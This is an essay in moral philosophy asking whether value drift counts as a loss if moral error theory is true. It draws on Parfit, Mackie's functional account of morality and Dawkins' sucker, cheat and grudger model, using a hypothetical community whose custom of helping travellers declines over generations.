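In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it. If he took the pill, he might later be very satisfied with his life and grateful for the change. But he judges the offer by what he wants now. He doesn't want anyone to be killed, and he knows that if he wanted to kill people, he would probably do it.

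His concern for the victims is enough for him to reach this decision, without a moral fact or any attachment to his own gentleness. If the pill guaranteed that he would spend the rest of his life locked in a comfortable room, that concern would no longer count against taking it. He might still refuse because he hates the idea of becoming such a person, but that is a different preference, like wanting one's descendants to be helpers even when the hospital looks after every traveller.

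A tea drinker would probably not mind a pill that made him like coffee better than tea. He wants to drink tea in the future only if he still desires it then, so losing the desire would not deprive him of anything he wants. People resist losing a desire when they want its object whether or not they will go on wanting it.

In Parfit's example of the nineteenth-century Russian, a young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give away the land automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses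 his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after making a friend promise not to give him any. But the middle-aged Russian is clear-headed. Parfit thinks that his wife can regard herself as still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, she made the promise to a different person, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

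An error theorist will deny that the wife has a moral obligation to either man, but the young man's preference doesn't depend on one. He wants the peasants to have the land even if he later wants to keep it, so his wife frustrates that preference if she gives in to the older man, and frustrates the older man's preference if she refuses. The settlement is simpler in one way, because the wife has to think of one man as two selves, whereas the founders and their successors are different people. No successor can claim to speak for a founder on the ground that he used to be that founder.

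A person needn't want all her present values to last. Parfit says we regard only a minority of our changes of mind as corruptions, and most people would be glad to correct a value that rested on a factual mistake. They may feel differently about a change that comes from habit. Someone who moves to a city with extreme inequality may find after a few years that it no longer angers her, though nobody has given her a reason to be less angry. A founder could want the custom of helping travellers to continue unless her descendants learn something that would have changed her own mind. Argument might then end the custom without frustrating her preference, but if selection ends it, her preference is frustrated, because the later people have learned nothing about travellers that she didn't know.

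It is harder to say whether people are *right* to judge later values by present ones. Parfit discusses a young man, imagined by Thomas Nagel, who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. The young man could treat both sets of values as preferences and make sure he can still become respectable later. Or he could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight at all. Parfit argues that if we think values can be more or less justified, we must give priority to those we now think are better justified, because it would be irrational to give equal weight to what we believe is worthwhile and what we believe is contemptible.

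An error theorist can't defend a moral ideal in this way, because she doesn't think her present moral beliefs are any truer than the ones she will have later. She can still act on what she wants now, and in practice she can hardly do anything else, since desires she doesn't yet have can't move her. This explains why she resists the change, but it doesn't show that her present desires should take priority over her later ones.

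### Is it "only" frustrated preference?

Even if error theory is true, value drift may involve losses other than frustrated preferences. The traveller with the broken leg may suffer a personal loss, and the custom may have stopped doing something useful. It is also odd to call a frustrated preference minor compared with a real moral loss, since nobody has ever suffered a moral loss if error theory is true. Some of the 600 founders may have cared about the custom more than about anything else in their lives.

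Kahane recounts a similar conversation between R. M. Hare and a young Swiss guest who had read Camus and despaired, believing that nothing mattered. Hare asked what the word "matters" was for, and persuaded his guest that we use it to express concern, which is always somebody's. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and according to Hare, this ended the crisis. Parfit, who thought that some things really do matter, objected that Hare never tried to remind the young man that suffering, for example, is one of them. Kahane adds that they might each be half right. If "matters" means "matters objectively", as Parfit thought, and nothing matters objectively, as Hare thought, then the guest was right that nothing mattered, and his caring about things was irrelevant.

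But the guest's concerns were real, even if he was right about the word. A founder can agree with Kahane that her caring about the custom doesn't make it matter, and still care what happens to it.

Sharon Street goes further in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", her reply to Parfit's later argument that nothing matters if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to do. The reply appears in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection edited by Peter Singer. Street holds that things matter from the standpoint of creatures who value them and don't need to matter from any other. She isn't an error theorist, because she thinks claims about value can be true, and that their truth depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, Street (2006) argues that this kind of view fits well with the fact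 that evolution and other non-rational causes have shaped what we value, and that realists can't explain how those causes would have led us to independent truths about value.

Some people draw the opposite lesson from such causes. They argue that we have our values only because certain conditions produced them, so if new conditions produce other values, we should let the old ones go. This proves too much, because *every* value has causes that might have turned out differently, and by the same reasoning we should hold on to none of them. The argument also relies on a "should". Someone who accepts that she cares about suffering because of an evolutionary accident can reply that she still cares about it, and that she can be indifferent to the accident without being indifferent to suffering. Her opponent may say that she is merely attached to the values she happens to have. She can agree, because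 the argument was supposed to give her a reason to abandon that attachment and hasn't done so.

On Street's view, a founder could say that the drift is bad from her standpoint, not just that she doesn't want it. She could also be mistaken about this. If her only reason for wanting descendants who help travellers was that she thought travellers would always need them, then by her own standards she had no reason to mind the drift once the hospital opened. So the view distinguishes a preference that would survive her own scrutiny from one that wouldn't. But it doesn't imply that the drift is a loss regardless of what anyone values, and an error theorist who rejects its claims about truth can still distinguish between the two kinds of preference.

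Perhaps "preference" understates what the founders have. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how we would feel if we knew humanity was about to disappear, for instance because everyone had become infertile. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he takes our likely distress to show that we care about things we will never experience, and that valuing something involves wanting it to last. There are exceptions, since people who value a play don't want it to go on for ever. But it seems true of the founders, who valued a custom and wanted it to continue.

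Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out four conditions that Scheffler elsewhere gives for valuing something for its own sake. To meet them, a founder must believe the custom is good, be open to emotions about it (such as pride when a member stops and anger when one walks past), experience those emotions as appropriate, and tend to treat facts about the custom as reasons when she decides what to do. A desire already involves part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who desires tea tends to feel and think in certain ways until she gets it, as well as making herself a cup. But she needn't think those feelings are appropriate.

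If the belief that the custom is good is a belief in moral goodness, an error theorist thinks it is untrue. If valuing requires that belief, she can't value the custom in Scheffler's sense without contradicting herself. Kubala argues that valuing doesn't require it. His example is Rafael, who thinks that professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in football while living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. Rafael follows the players, arranges to watch matches, is downcast when Germany loses and sees nothing inappropriate in being so. When asked, he still says that football isn't a worthy pursuit. To test whether he values football or really values the excitement around the tournament, Kubala suggests seeing whether he keeps watching after the tournament ends.

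If Kubala is right, a founder can still value the custom after she stops believing that it is morally good. But his examples are football and trashy television, and people may find it easier to love these without believing in them than to make sacrifices for a custom they don't believe in. Kahane's bird-watcher is also a reason for caution, though less so if the founder still believes that the custom is good in some non-moral way.

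Valuing explains why a substitute may not make up for a loss, which a count of preferences leaves out. Kubala says that if we value something only as a means, we would give it up without a sense of loss once we could get the same benefits elsewhere. A founder who valued the custom only for getting travellers off the road would be content with the hospital, but one who valued the custom itself would not, and it wouldn't console her to learn that 10,000 later people had got what they wanted. Still, we could describe her loss by listing her preferences in enough detail, including her preference for this custom over any substitute. The loss remains relative to her, and someone who never valued the custom has not suffered it.

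By the time the last helper dies, nobody in the settlement values the custom. In a dialogue in Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?*, Jack worries about a future in which the things that matter to us now no longer matter to anyone. Jill replies that this future hasn't arrived, and that things can matter now even if nothing will matter then. A founder could accept Jill's reply and still care about the future, because part of what matters to her now is what happens to travellers after she is gone.

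## Whether the error extends to well-being and to reasons

When the drift frustrates a founder's preference, an error theorist can report this as a fact. It doesn't follow that the frustration is bad for the founder or anyone else, or that anyone has a reason to prevent it. "Bad for her" and "a reason to" are evaluative expressions, like "wrong", and an argument that every claim about wrongness is untrue may also apply to claims about well-being and reasons. If it does, even the traveller with the broken leg, who seemed the clearest victim of the drift, would have suffered no personal loss.

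### An argument from pain

Fletcher (2018), in *Pain for the moral error theory?*, turns this threat against moral error theory. His strategy, which philosophers call companions in guilt, is to find another kind of talk that has the feature error theorists object to in morality but that hardly anyone is willing to give up. If the feature doesn't discredit that talk, it doesn't discredit morality either. The best-known version pairs moral claims with claims about which beliefs are justified. Fletcher thinks error theorists can plausibly reply that a reason to believe something may just be whatever makes a true belief more likely, and there is nothing queer about that. So he instead pairs moral claims with prudential claims, which are about what is good or bad for a person, such as "Pain harms people" and "Joan ought to change career".

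His argument has two premises:

1. If the arguments for moral error theory succeed, then those arguments, or close analogues of them, also establish an error theory about prudential claims.
2. An error theory about prudential claims is false.

It follows that the arguments for moral error theory fail. Anyone who rejects premise 2 must say that no pain was ever bad for the person who felt it. In the settlement, it would be untrue that a traveller who lies on the road all night with a broken leg fares worse than one whose leg a helper sets within the hour. Fletcher claims only that rejecting premise 2 is at least as implausible as holding that no belief is more justified than any other.

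Fletcher supports premise 1 with a thought experiment about two planets. On one, people think that only contemplation is good for a person. They advise their friends to have fun only if it helps them contemplate, and they envy anyone with more time to contemplate. On the other, people think that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad, so they advise their friends to exercise only if it feels good. The two peoples seem to disagree about well-being. But if "good for you" meant "pleasant for you", the contemplators would not be talking about well-being. Fletcher thinks we could tell a similar story about long life, satisfied desires or any other ordinary property. So "good for" seems to refer to an irreducibly normative property, one that is not identical to any natural property, and many error theorists say that nothing has such properties.

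### Well-being without categorical reasons

Jaquet (2023), in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, replies that error theorists object to different things. Some object to irreducibly normative properties, and he grants that the two planets are a problem for them. Others, including Joyce, object to categorical reasons. "You ought not to set a cat on fire" implies a categorical reason, but "You should quit smoking" arguably doesn't, since Jaquet says you should keep smoking if your plan is to get cancer. An error theorist who objects only to categorical reasons can reject the claim about the cat and accept the claim about smoking, even if facts about what is good for people aren't natural facts.

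Fletcher tried to rule out this reply. Error theorists deny that moral values and duties exist, as well as moral reasons, and he takes this to show that their real target is irreducible normativity in general. Jaquet answers that they can object to moral values and duties because of the categorical reasons these would generate. This seems right, so Fletcher's argument doesn't work against every moral error theory.

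The reply is limited, though, because it makes the traveller's loss depend on what the traveller wants. Nearly everyone with a broken leg wants help, so nearly every traveller whom the later members ignore suffers a personal loss. A hermit who has chosen to die by the roadside suffers no such loss, and an error theorist who gives this reply can't add that he would have been better off with a splint whatever he wanted. The traveller's loss also gives a passing member no reason to help if that member doesn't care about him.

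Veit, in *Could we build a better world without morality?*, thinks the whole worry is a mistake. He argues that pleasures, pains and preferences exist whether or not there are moral facts, so things can still be better or worse for humans and other animals from their own point of view. This doesn't settle Fletcher's question, because Fletcher would agree that the pains exist and asks whether an error theorist can consistently call them bad for anyone.

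Ridge (2024), in *Normativity, prudence and welfare*, offers a more careful way to defend the claim that the traveller lost something. He separates "eating less fatty food would be good for me", a claim about welfare, from "prudentially, I ought to eat less fatty food". Only the second is normative in his sense. Someone who thinks that people should ignore tomorrow can still say what would be good for those people tomorrow. People usually infer what they ought to do directly from what would be good for them, but they also infer "I ought to do it" directly from "I promised", and even a nihilist can recognise a promise. On this view, someone who rejects every normative claim can still say that the drift made the traveller worse off.

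The two planets are also a difficulty for Ridge, who concedes that he needs to explain why disagreement about welfare looks so much like disagreement about morality. He argues that anyone who understands the word "welfare" must accept certain links between welfare and what people prudentially ought to do, but that these links hold only if some claims about what people prudentially ought to do are true. An error theorist can accept these conditional links and deny that any such claims are true. If this works, there can be personal loss even if a global normative error theory is true, though the traveller's loss then gives nobody, including the traveller, a reason to do anything.

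### When the founders are worse off

Unlike the travellers, the founders are dead when the drift affects them. One founder wanted a better than even chance that the first member to pass would help. The drift frustrates her preference in generation 228, some 5,700 years after her time. If that makes her worse off, it seems there should be a time when she is worse off, but by generation 228 she no longer exists. Epicurus argued similarly about death itself, saying that death is absent while we exist and that we no longer exist when it comes.

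George Pitcher, in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), argues that "a dead person" can mean either the remains in the grave, which nothing can harm, or the person as she was when she was alive. An event after her death can make it true that she was unfortunate while she lived. Pitcher's example is Ronald Reagan, who was president at the time. If the world blew up during the next presidency, Reagan would already have been the second-to-last president while he was in office. The explosion would make that description true of him without changing him retroactively.

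Joel Feinberg adopted this account in *Harm to Others* (1984), where one meaning of "harm" is a setback to an interest. On his view, a person whose interest fails after her death was in a harmed condition from the time she acquired the interest. So the founder is already worse off on the day she acquires a stake in the custom's survival. Feinberg also uses "harm" to mean wronging someone, but an error theorist can't say that the drift wrongs the founders.

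Critics find this date hard to accept. The founder may be cheerful, respected and surrounded by helpers, and her days would pass in the same way if the custom were going to last for ever. If somebody in generation 200 found a way to halt the drift while most members still helped, it would turn out that she had never been worse off. Defenders can point out that people often suffer misfortunes they don't feel. A man whose business partner is secretly robbing him is worse off even while he is smiling. But he loses the money during his life, whereas the founder has the custom for as long as she lives. Pitcher's example removes the suspicion of backward causation, but it doesn't show that we are better or worse off because of what later events make true of us, since being the last president but one does Reagan no harm.

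Alternatively, the founder's misfortune may have no date. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that we can locate a person exactly in time even if we can't locate everything good or bad that happens to him. In that case, the drift might make the founder's life as a whole worse without making any particular day of it worse. Aristotle thought it would be odd if the dead became happy and wretched by turns as their descendants' fortunes changed, but also odd if those fortunes didn't affect them for at least some time. This view might allow a founder's life to go worse because of her grandchildren, but hardly because of people born thousands of years later.

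Even if events after death can make a life go worse, not every frustrated desire does. Parfit wants the stranger he met on a train to succeed, even after he has forgotten her, but it would be strange if her promotions made his own life go better. He draws this conclusion in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, using a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and long after he has forgotten their meeting, the stranger does. Parfit finds it implausible that this is good for him. He considers a narrower theory, on which only a person's desires about her own life affect how well it goes.

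A founder who only wanted travellers to get help is in Parfit's position on the train. The drift frustrates her desire but doesn't make her worse off. A founder who spent her life building the custom, and wanted it to be a lasting achievement, has a better claim to have lost something. Parfit gives the similar example of a parent who tries to give his children a good start, but whose mistakes ruin their lives after his death. On the narrower theory, the parent's life has gone worse because he failed at something he wanted to do with it. Still, most members went on helping strangers for more than 5,000 years, so the founder might not consider the custom a failure.

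### Whether anyone has a reason to resist

A person can have a reason to bring something about even if it won't do her any good. If Parfit had known of a cure for the stranger's disease, his wish for the stranger to recover would have been reason enough to mention it. Joyce accepts reasons of this kind. According to Jaquet, Joyce thinks that, apart from reasons that depend on conventions, a person has a reason to do something exactly when a fully informed version of herself who deliberates flawlessly would advise her to do it. This advice depends on what the actual person wants. Joyce argues that a person can sensibly ask "So what?" when told what an impartial observer would advise, but not when told what a perfectly rational version of herself would advise.

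On this view, a founder can truly say "I have a reason to resist the drift" if her informed counterpart would agree. She can also be wrong. If she wants only that travellers get help, and her counterpart knows that the neighbouring town will open a hospital, the counterpart may advise her to save her effort. On this theory, a later member who doesn't care about strangers has no reason to resist, and a founder who accepts the theory can't accuse him of overlooking one.

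Mathew Bedke doubts that an error theorist can accept some reasons and call others queer. As Jaquet reports, Bedke thinks that every reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, so anything strange about moral reasons must lie in this relation of counting in favour. On this view, accepting only some reasons is like disbelieving in witches but making an exception for those who cast spells only on themselves. Jaquet replies that a combination can be strange even if its parts aren't. Causes, past events and future events are all unremarkable, but a future event that caused a past one would be very strange. Similarly, facts that count in favour of acts may be strange only if they do so regardless of what the agent wants.

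Brendan Cline objects that these error theorists never explain why a desire has any authority over what a person does. Jaquet thinks they can admit this and still hold that it is a brute fact that desires give us reasons. That position is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who became an error theorist because they disliked unexplained facts about reasons.

Jonas Olson avoids the problem by making hypothetical reasons less mysterious. According to Williams's *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, Olson thinks that at least some claims about hypothetical reasons reduce to claims about what a person wants and what would efficiently bring it about. Such claims can be true, but not if they also ascribe an irreducible relation of counting in favour. So when one of Olson's founders says that she has a reason to resist the drift, her claim can be true only if it means no more than that resisting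 would serve what she wants.

Bart Streumer, in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), defends an error theory about all normative judgments, including judgments about evidence, well-being and the means to our ends. If a founder says "I can keep the custom going only if I make it cheaper to be a helper", Streumer can agree that this is true. But he counts it as a judgment about what she has reason to do only if she adds something like "and I ought to do what I want to do", which is untrue on his theory. Williams points out that Olson and Streumer needn't disagree about the truth of anything the founder says. They disagree about whether her bare statement about means and ends counts as a claim about reasons.

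Streumer thinks that nobody can believe his theory. It implies that there is no reason to believe anything, and he holds that people can't believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. He thinks this inability helps his case, because it would explain why his arguments fail to convince people even if they are sound. Several philosophers, including Olson, have replied that we can believe the theory.

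### Advice without norms

If Streumer is right, it is not true that the founders should resist the drift or that they should let it happen. That seems to leave nothing to recommend. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, note a similar difficulty with the now-what problem, which asks what error theorists should do with moral talk. This is a normative question, and some error theorists deny that there are any normative facts to answer it with. Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether the question can be normative, but argues that it can be for a moral error theorist.

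Williams accepts Streumer's theory for the sake of argument and proposes asking instead what would most effectively promote the error theorist's desires. He calls the answers recommendations. A recommendation doesn't imply that anyone ought to follow it, so it can be true even if Streumer's theory is correct.

An adviser could give the founders useful advice in this form, without using the word "should". The odds of helpers to non-helpers fall by 2% a generation because helping puts helpers at a disadvantage. If the other members made up for enough of this disadvantage to reduce the fall to 1%, helpers would drop to half the population after ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 457 generations, instead of 227. If they made up for all of it, the share of helpers would stay at 99%. A yearly speech in praise of helping would not slow the decline if it changed neither the disadvantage nor what children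 learn from their parents.

One objection is that following a recommendation is arbitrary if there is no reason to do what one wants. Williams is willing to accept this on one understanding of "arbitrary", but doubts that it would bother an error theorist. It would be odd for a founder to agree that she wants the custom to last, and that sharing the cost is the best way to achieve this, but refuse to act until somebody gave her a normative reason. Williams presents this as a prediction about her psychology, and for most people it is surely correct.

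His further assumption, that error theorists want much the same things as everyone else, is less secure. Kahane expects people who believe that nothing matters to lose many of their concerns. Williams answers that a growing number of philosophers accept a normative error theory without seeming to have lost theirs. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. It may also be skewed, since people who stopped caring about most things would be unlikely to keep publishing philosophy.

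*The Goal Problem in the 'Now What' Problem* raises a difficulty for desire-based answers in general. It argues that once we describe people's goals in enough detail to support a particular proposal, people probably no longer share them. For example, 900 of the 1,000 founders would say they want the custom to last, but 300 of those 900 want this only if later people want it too. A charter that forced unwilling descendants to help would serve the other 600 and do nothing for the 300. Williams allows that his recommendations may not suit people with unusual desires, but the founders' desires are ordinary, and the advice still has to differ from founder to founder.

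Some advice is also harder to replace. In *A Distinction Without a Difference?*, Lillehammer objects that if all moral claims are mistaken, nobody can give good moral advice, although people plainly do. He imagines someone who can't decide whether to speak out at a meeting. If she is unsure how it would affect her career, a friend who knows the institution can help, and an error theorist can explain how. But she may be unsure how much integrity matters compared with loyalty and self-interest. A friend could help her find out which she cares about most, but Lillehammer thinks good advice can show real moral insight. A founder torn between the travellers and the freedom of her descendants might want that kind of advice too, and the method can't supply it.

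Williams uses his method to defend revolutionary normative subjectivism, a way to keep using normative words. The speaker first decides what she wants a given kind of normative talk to achieve. She then uses its words to report that desire or her beliefs about how to satisfy it. Suppose a founder wants moral talk to get strangers helped. When she says "it would be wrong to let the custom die", she reports her belief that letting it die is a poor way to get strangers helped. Her statement can be true. Revisionary expressivists would have her use the same words to express an attitude without reporting one.

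She could say all this in plain words, but Williams thinks "wrong" is more likely to move people, especially listeners who still take it in the ordinary sense. He cites studies in which a class on the ethics of eating meat led students to eat less of it, managers responded better to moral than to economic language, and a moral appeal to credit-card customers reduced defaults. We can learn little from these studies about a community where everyone knew that speakers used "wrong" only to report their own aims. Williams thinks the word might keep some of its force even for error theorists who use it in the new sense, but says evidence for this may be hard to find.

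Two people who use moral words in this way can disagree about whether sharing the cost would keep the custom going if they want the same thing from moral talk, but they can't really disagree about the drift if they want different things. A later member who wants moral talk to keep life free of burdens can say "it isn't wrong to let the custom die", and that statement may be as true as the founder's because the two are reporting different aims. So the proposal lets a founder call the drift wrong, but the loss she reports is still a loss relative to her own aims.

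Functional loss doesn't depend on reasons either, because it is a fact about what a practice used to do for people and no longer does. The table shows which losses an error theorist can acknowledge and what a founder can truly say about resisting the drift.

| How far the error extends | Moral loss | Personal loss | Loss by someone's lights | Functional loss | What a founder can truly say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
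| Moral claims only, because there are no categorical reasons (Joyce) | No | Yes, where it depends on what the person wants | Yes | Yes | "I have a reason to resist the drift" |
| All irreducibly normative claims, with some hypothetical reasons reduced to means and ends (Olson) | No | Only if well-being is a natural property, or claims about it are not normative | Yes | Yes | "Resisting would serve what I want", which may count as a claim about reasons |
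| All normative claims (Streumer) | No | Only if claims about well-being are not normative | Yes | Yes | "Resisting would serve what I want", which does not count as a claim about reasons |

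## Morality as a social device that value drift can break

An error theorist can acknowledge functional loss no matter how far she thinks the error extends. Whether value drift causes such a loss depends on what morality does for people, which Mackie discussed at length. He argued in the first part of *Ethics* that there are no objective values, then recommended moral principles in much of the rest of the book.

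This looks inconsistent, and philosophers still discuss it. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Mackie thought that once we have seen what is false in ordinary moral belief, we can take advantage of the "malleability of ethics" and work out which constraints on action would do most good, given how people are motivated. Ridge, in *Reinventing Ethics*, suggests a reading on which Mackie's own moral claims could be true, because he treats "good" and "ought" as words whose meaning depends on context. Ridge admits that anyone who accepts this reading has to explain in what sense such a morality is still normative. Either way, Mackie's account of the purpose of morality doesn't require objective values.

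### What Mackie thought morality is for

In the fifth chapter, "The Object of Morality", Mackie draws on Protagoras, Hobbes, Hume and his contemporary G. J. Warnock. They broadly agree that because people have limited resources and limited sympathies, they compete and miss chances to cooperate that would have benefited them all. Morality counteracts the limited sympathies by restraining people from acting on their inclinations at others' expense. Hobbes wanted an absolute ruler to impose this restraint. The philosopher Dale Jamieson points out that a moral system can support such a ruler or partly replace him, since it rewards some behaviour and informally punishes other behaviour.

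Mackie uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem. In this dilemma, two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if neither had. Two soldiers, Tom and Dan, hold neighbouring posts against an enemy advance. If both stay, they will probably hold out until relief arrives. If both run, the enemy breaks through at once and each is less likely to survive than if both had stayed. If only one runs, he has the best chance of surviving and the other has the worst. The table gives invented figures for their chances of survival, with Tom's first.

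| | Dan stays | Dan runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays | 70%, 70% | 20%, 90% |
| Tom runs | 90%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

If Dan stays, Tom raises his chance of surviving from 70% to 90% by running. If Dan runs, Tom raises it from 20% to 40% by running. So Tom runs whatever he expects Dan to do. Dan reasons the same way, so both run and each has a 40% chance, when staying would have given them both 70%. Both would have done better if they had been chained to their posts, and Mackie suggests that a tradition of honour and loyalty can serve as an invisible chain.

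Suppose each soldier dreads disgrace as much as he would dread a 25-point fall in his chance of survival. Running would raise that chance by only 20 points, so both men stay, and each has a 70% chance. Neither has to care about the other, and it needn't be true that running away is dishonourable. But both must dread disgrace this much. If only Tom does, he stays while Dan runs, and Tom's chance is 20%.

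Suppose that over several generations the dread of disgrace fades from 25 points to 15. The soldiers' behaviour doesn't change until it drops below 20. Then both run, and their chance of survival falls from 70% to 40%. These later soldiers care less about honour than their predecessors did, but they care just as much about staying alive, so the drift has set back one of their own aims.

Mackie saw morality as a "functional device" that changes significantly as the human condition changes. Some drift may therefore keep the device working. For example, if armies stop fighting from fixed posts, soldiers can lose their horror of leaving a post without losing anything they need.

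### Cheats, suckers and grudgers

The soldiers' example shows why a shared disposition is useful but not whether it can last. *The Law of the Jungle* (Mackie, 1978) takes up that question with a model from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In the model, dangerous ticks infest a species of bird. A bird can remove ticks from most of its body with its beak but needs another bird to remove those on top of its head. Dawkins imagines three inherited strategies. A sucker grooms any bird that needs it. A cheat accepts grooming and never grooms anyone. A grudger grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it, but never again grooms a bird that refused to return the favour.

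If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats always do better, because they get groomed without spending time grooming others. The suckers gradually die out, even if the ticks then kill the whole population, which would have survived if every bird had been a sucker. Dawkins calls a strategy evolutionarily stable, relative to its rivals, if it will survive indefinitely in competition with them. Of these two strategies, only cheating is stable relative to the other.

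Adding grudgers makes two outcomes possible. If most birds are cheats, the cheats do best and the others die out. But if the share of grudgers starts above some critical level, the cheats wipe out the suckers and then die out, since they have nobody left to exploit.

An example with invented figures shows how such a critical level might arise. Suppose a bird gains 4 when it is groomed and loses 1 when it grooms another. Every pair of birds meets ten times, and both birds need grooming at each meeting. The table shows the total gain of the bird on the left.

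| | From a sucker | From a grudger | From a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 30 | 30 | −10 |
| Grudger | 30 | 30 | −1 |
| Cheat | 40 | 4 | 0 |

With no suckers, grudgers do better than cheats once they make up more than 1 in 27 of the population, or about 3.7%. If half the birds are suckers, grudgers do worse than cheats until they make up about 20%. The suckers don't harm the grudgers directly, but each one adds 40 to every cheat's payoff. Unconditional helpers therefore endanger conditional ones by letting cheats multiply, possibly until the cheats wipe out the grudgers too.

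Mackie notes that suckers and grudgers behave the same way while there are no cheats, so neither strategy does better. A population could therefore contain any proportion of suckers without showing any sign of danger. But the more suckers it contains, the faster cheats will spread once mutation or immigration introduces them.

Mackie found that only the grudger strategy, of the three, was healthy in the long run. A population of suckers would flourish, but cheats could invade it. A population of cheats can resist the other two strategies but may die of ticks. Mackie added that if the birds lived in isolated regions, the cheat populations might die out and grudgers might recolonise their territory. He took this to be a genuine, though exceptional, case of natural selection between groups, which Dawkins's book had said could not happen. Dawkins agreed that it could happen in this case but stressed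 that the groups had to be isolated.

Mackie then likened grudgers to reciprocal altruists, who repay good with good and evil with evil, and suckers to saints, who follow Socrates and Jesus in repaying evil with good. He remarked that the model seems to give fresh support to Nietzsche's view that moralities of the Christian type have a deplorable influence. But he saw little danger in practice, because reciprocal altruism is still dominant in every human society after two thousand years of contrary teaching, and thoroughgoing saints and cheats are both rare. He thought saintly behaviour doesn't spread as easily as the saintly slogan.

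He also warned that nobody can argue directly from what birds do to what people ought to do, or simply apply a biological model to human life. Mary Midgley attacked the paper in "Gene-Juggling" (1979), partly because in the model a single gene controls each strategy. Mackie and Dawkins replied in 1981, and Midgley continued the argument in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983). Her point about genes matters less for the settlement, where children only have to take after their parents and could do so through upbringing alone.

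### Whether cooperation fails in the settlement

The settlement contains only helpers and non-helpers, so it resembles the birds before the grudgers arrive. The helpers dwindle for the same reason the suckers do. The other members' resulting loss depends on who the strangers are.

If the travellers are outsiders who pass through once and never return, the settlement's members get nothing back for helping them, and so lose nothing when the helping stops. The functional loss is to the travellers, at least to those who set out without splints or spare food because they were counting on the settlement.

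Now suppose the settlement is so large that most members are strangers. Each member breaks a leg on the road once in a lifetime and once passes somebody else who has. As with the birds, a member gains 4 from being helped and loses 1 by helping. In generation 0, when 99% help, a helper can expect to gain 0.99 × 4 − 1 = 2.96 and a non-helper 3.96. In generation 455, when 1% help, a helper can expect to lose 0.96 and a non-helper to gain 0.04. In every generation, non-helpers do better than helpers by 1, because they avoid the loss from helping. But even the non-helpers of generation 455 can expect to gain far less than the typical founder, who helped and could expect to gain 2.96.

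These later members may be content, since they have never known anything better, but each of them still wants someone to stop if he is lying in the road. The drift is then a loss judged by what they want as well as by what the founders wanted, so it can't be dismissed on the grounds that the founders are dead and outnumbered.

Another disposition, most obviously that of grudgers, might replace unconditional helping, but grudgers need to meet the same people again or at least hear about them. A grudger who comes across an injured stranger helps him, just as an unconditional helper would. If they never meet again, the grudger has no chance to withhold help later, so he loses as much by helping as an unconditional helper does, and grudgers decline at the same rate. Where people gossip, everyone may know that Ben walked past an injured neighbour. They can then leave Ben by the roadside when he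 is injured, so walking past is no longer an advantage. Unconditional helpers might then disappear while nearly every injured member still got help.

The same could be true of help for outsiders. A traveller who will never come back can't repay anyone, but members could refuse to help with the harvest of anyone who had ignored him. Members would then help travellers in order to stay on good terms with their neighbours. The travellers would still get their splints, though a founder who cared about the motive would be disappointed.

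If nothing takes over, cooperation may be hard to restore. In the model with ten meetings, conditional helpers spread only if they already make up more than 3.7% of a population otherwise made up of cheats. If they have fallen to 1%, they do worse than the cheats and keep declining. The breakdown can therefore continue even if all the later members wish that people helped one another, because any one of them who began to help would give something up with little chance of being helped in return.

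The settlement in the original case doesn't seem to have broken down, though. Its later members are doing well, and in the version with 1,000 founders their number has grown tenfold, whereas a bird population that stopped grooming might have died out. The members presumably still get what they need from one another, whether from grudgers, courts or family feeling, and the travellers bear most of the functional loss.

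### Cooperation for other purposes

A functional loss needn't frustrate any preference the founders had. Suppose merchants used to bring salt through the settlement because the road was safe, and the founders never thought about salt. As helping dwindles, the merchants begin to take another road, and the later members, who still want salt, have to go without it. The custom of helping had provided a benefit that nobody intended. The later members may not connect the lack of salt with their failure to help injured travellers.

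Value drift can also frustrate the founders' deepest wishes while leaving cooperation intact. The later members might keep every promise and share every harvest, but put the effort that once went into helping travellers into building racecourses. Their purposes would have changed, but there would be no functional loss in their dealings with each other, because promising and sharing would still serve them as well as before.

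This limits how much Mackie's account can help a founder. The members who torture travellers could be honest and loyal to one another, and their cooperation would make them better at catching people. Mackie's reasoning would explain why they keep their promises to each other, but it wouldn't give them a motive to spare outsiders who have nothing to offer and no power to retaliate.

### Whether morality does more good than harm

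The argument so far has assumed that morality is useful, so that people get less of what they want when it breaks down. Mackie's own paper contains a reason to doubt this. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for any cultural item that spreads by imitation, such as a tune or a fashion. Mackie pointed out that a meme may spread just because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits anyone, and suggested that belief in hell fire might be an example. So even if every known society has had a moral system, it doesn't follow that those systems benefited their societies.

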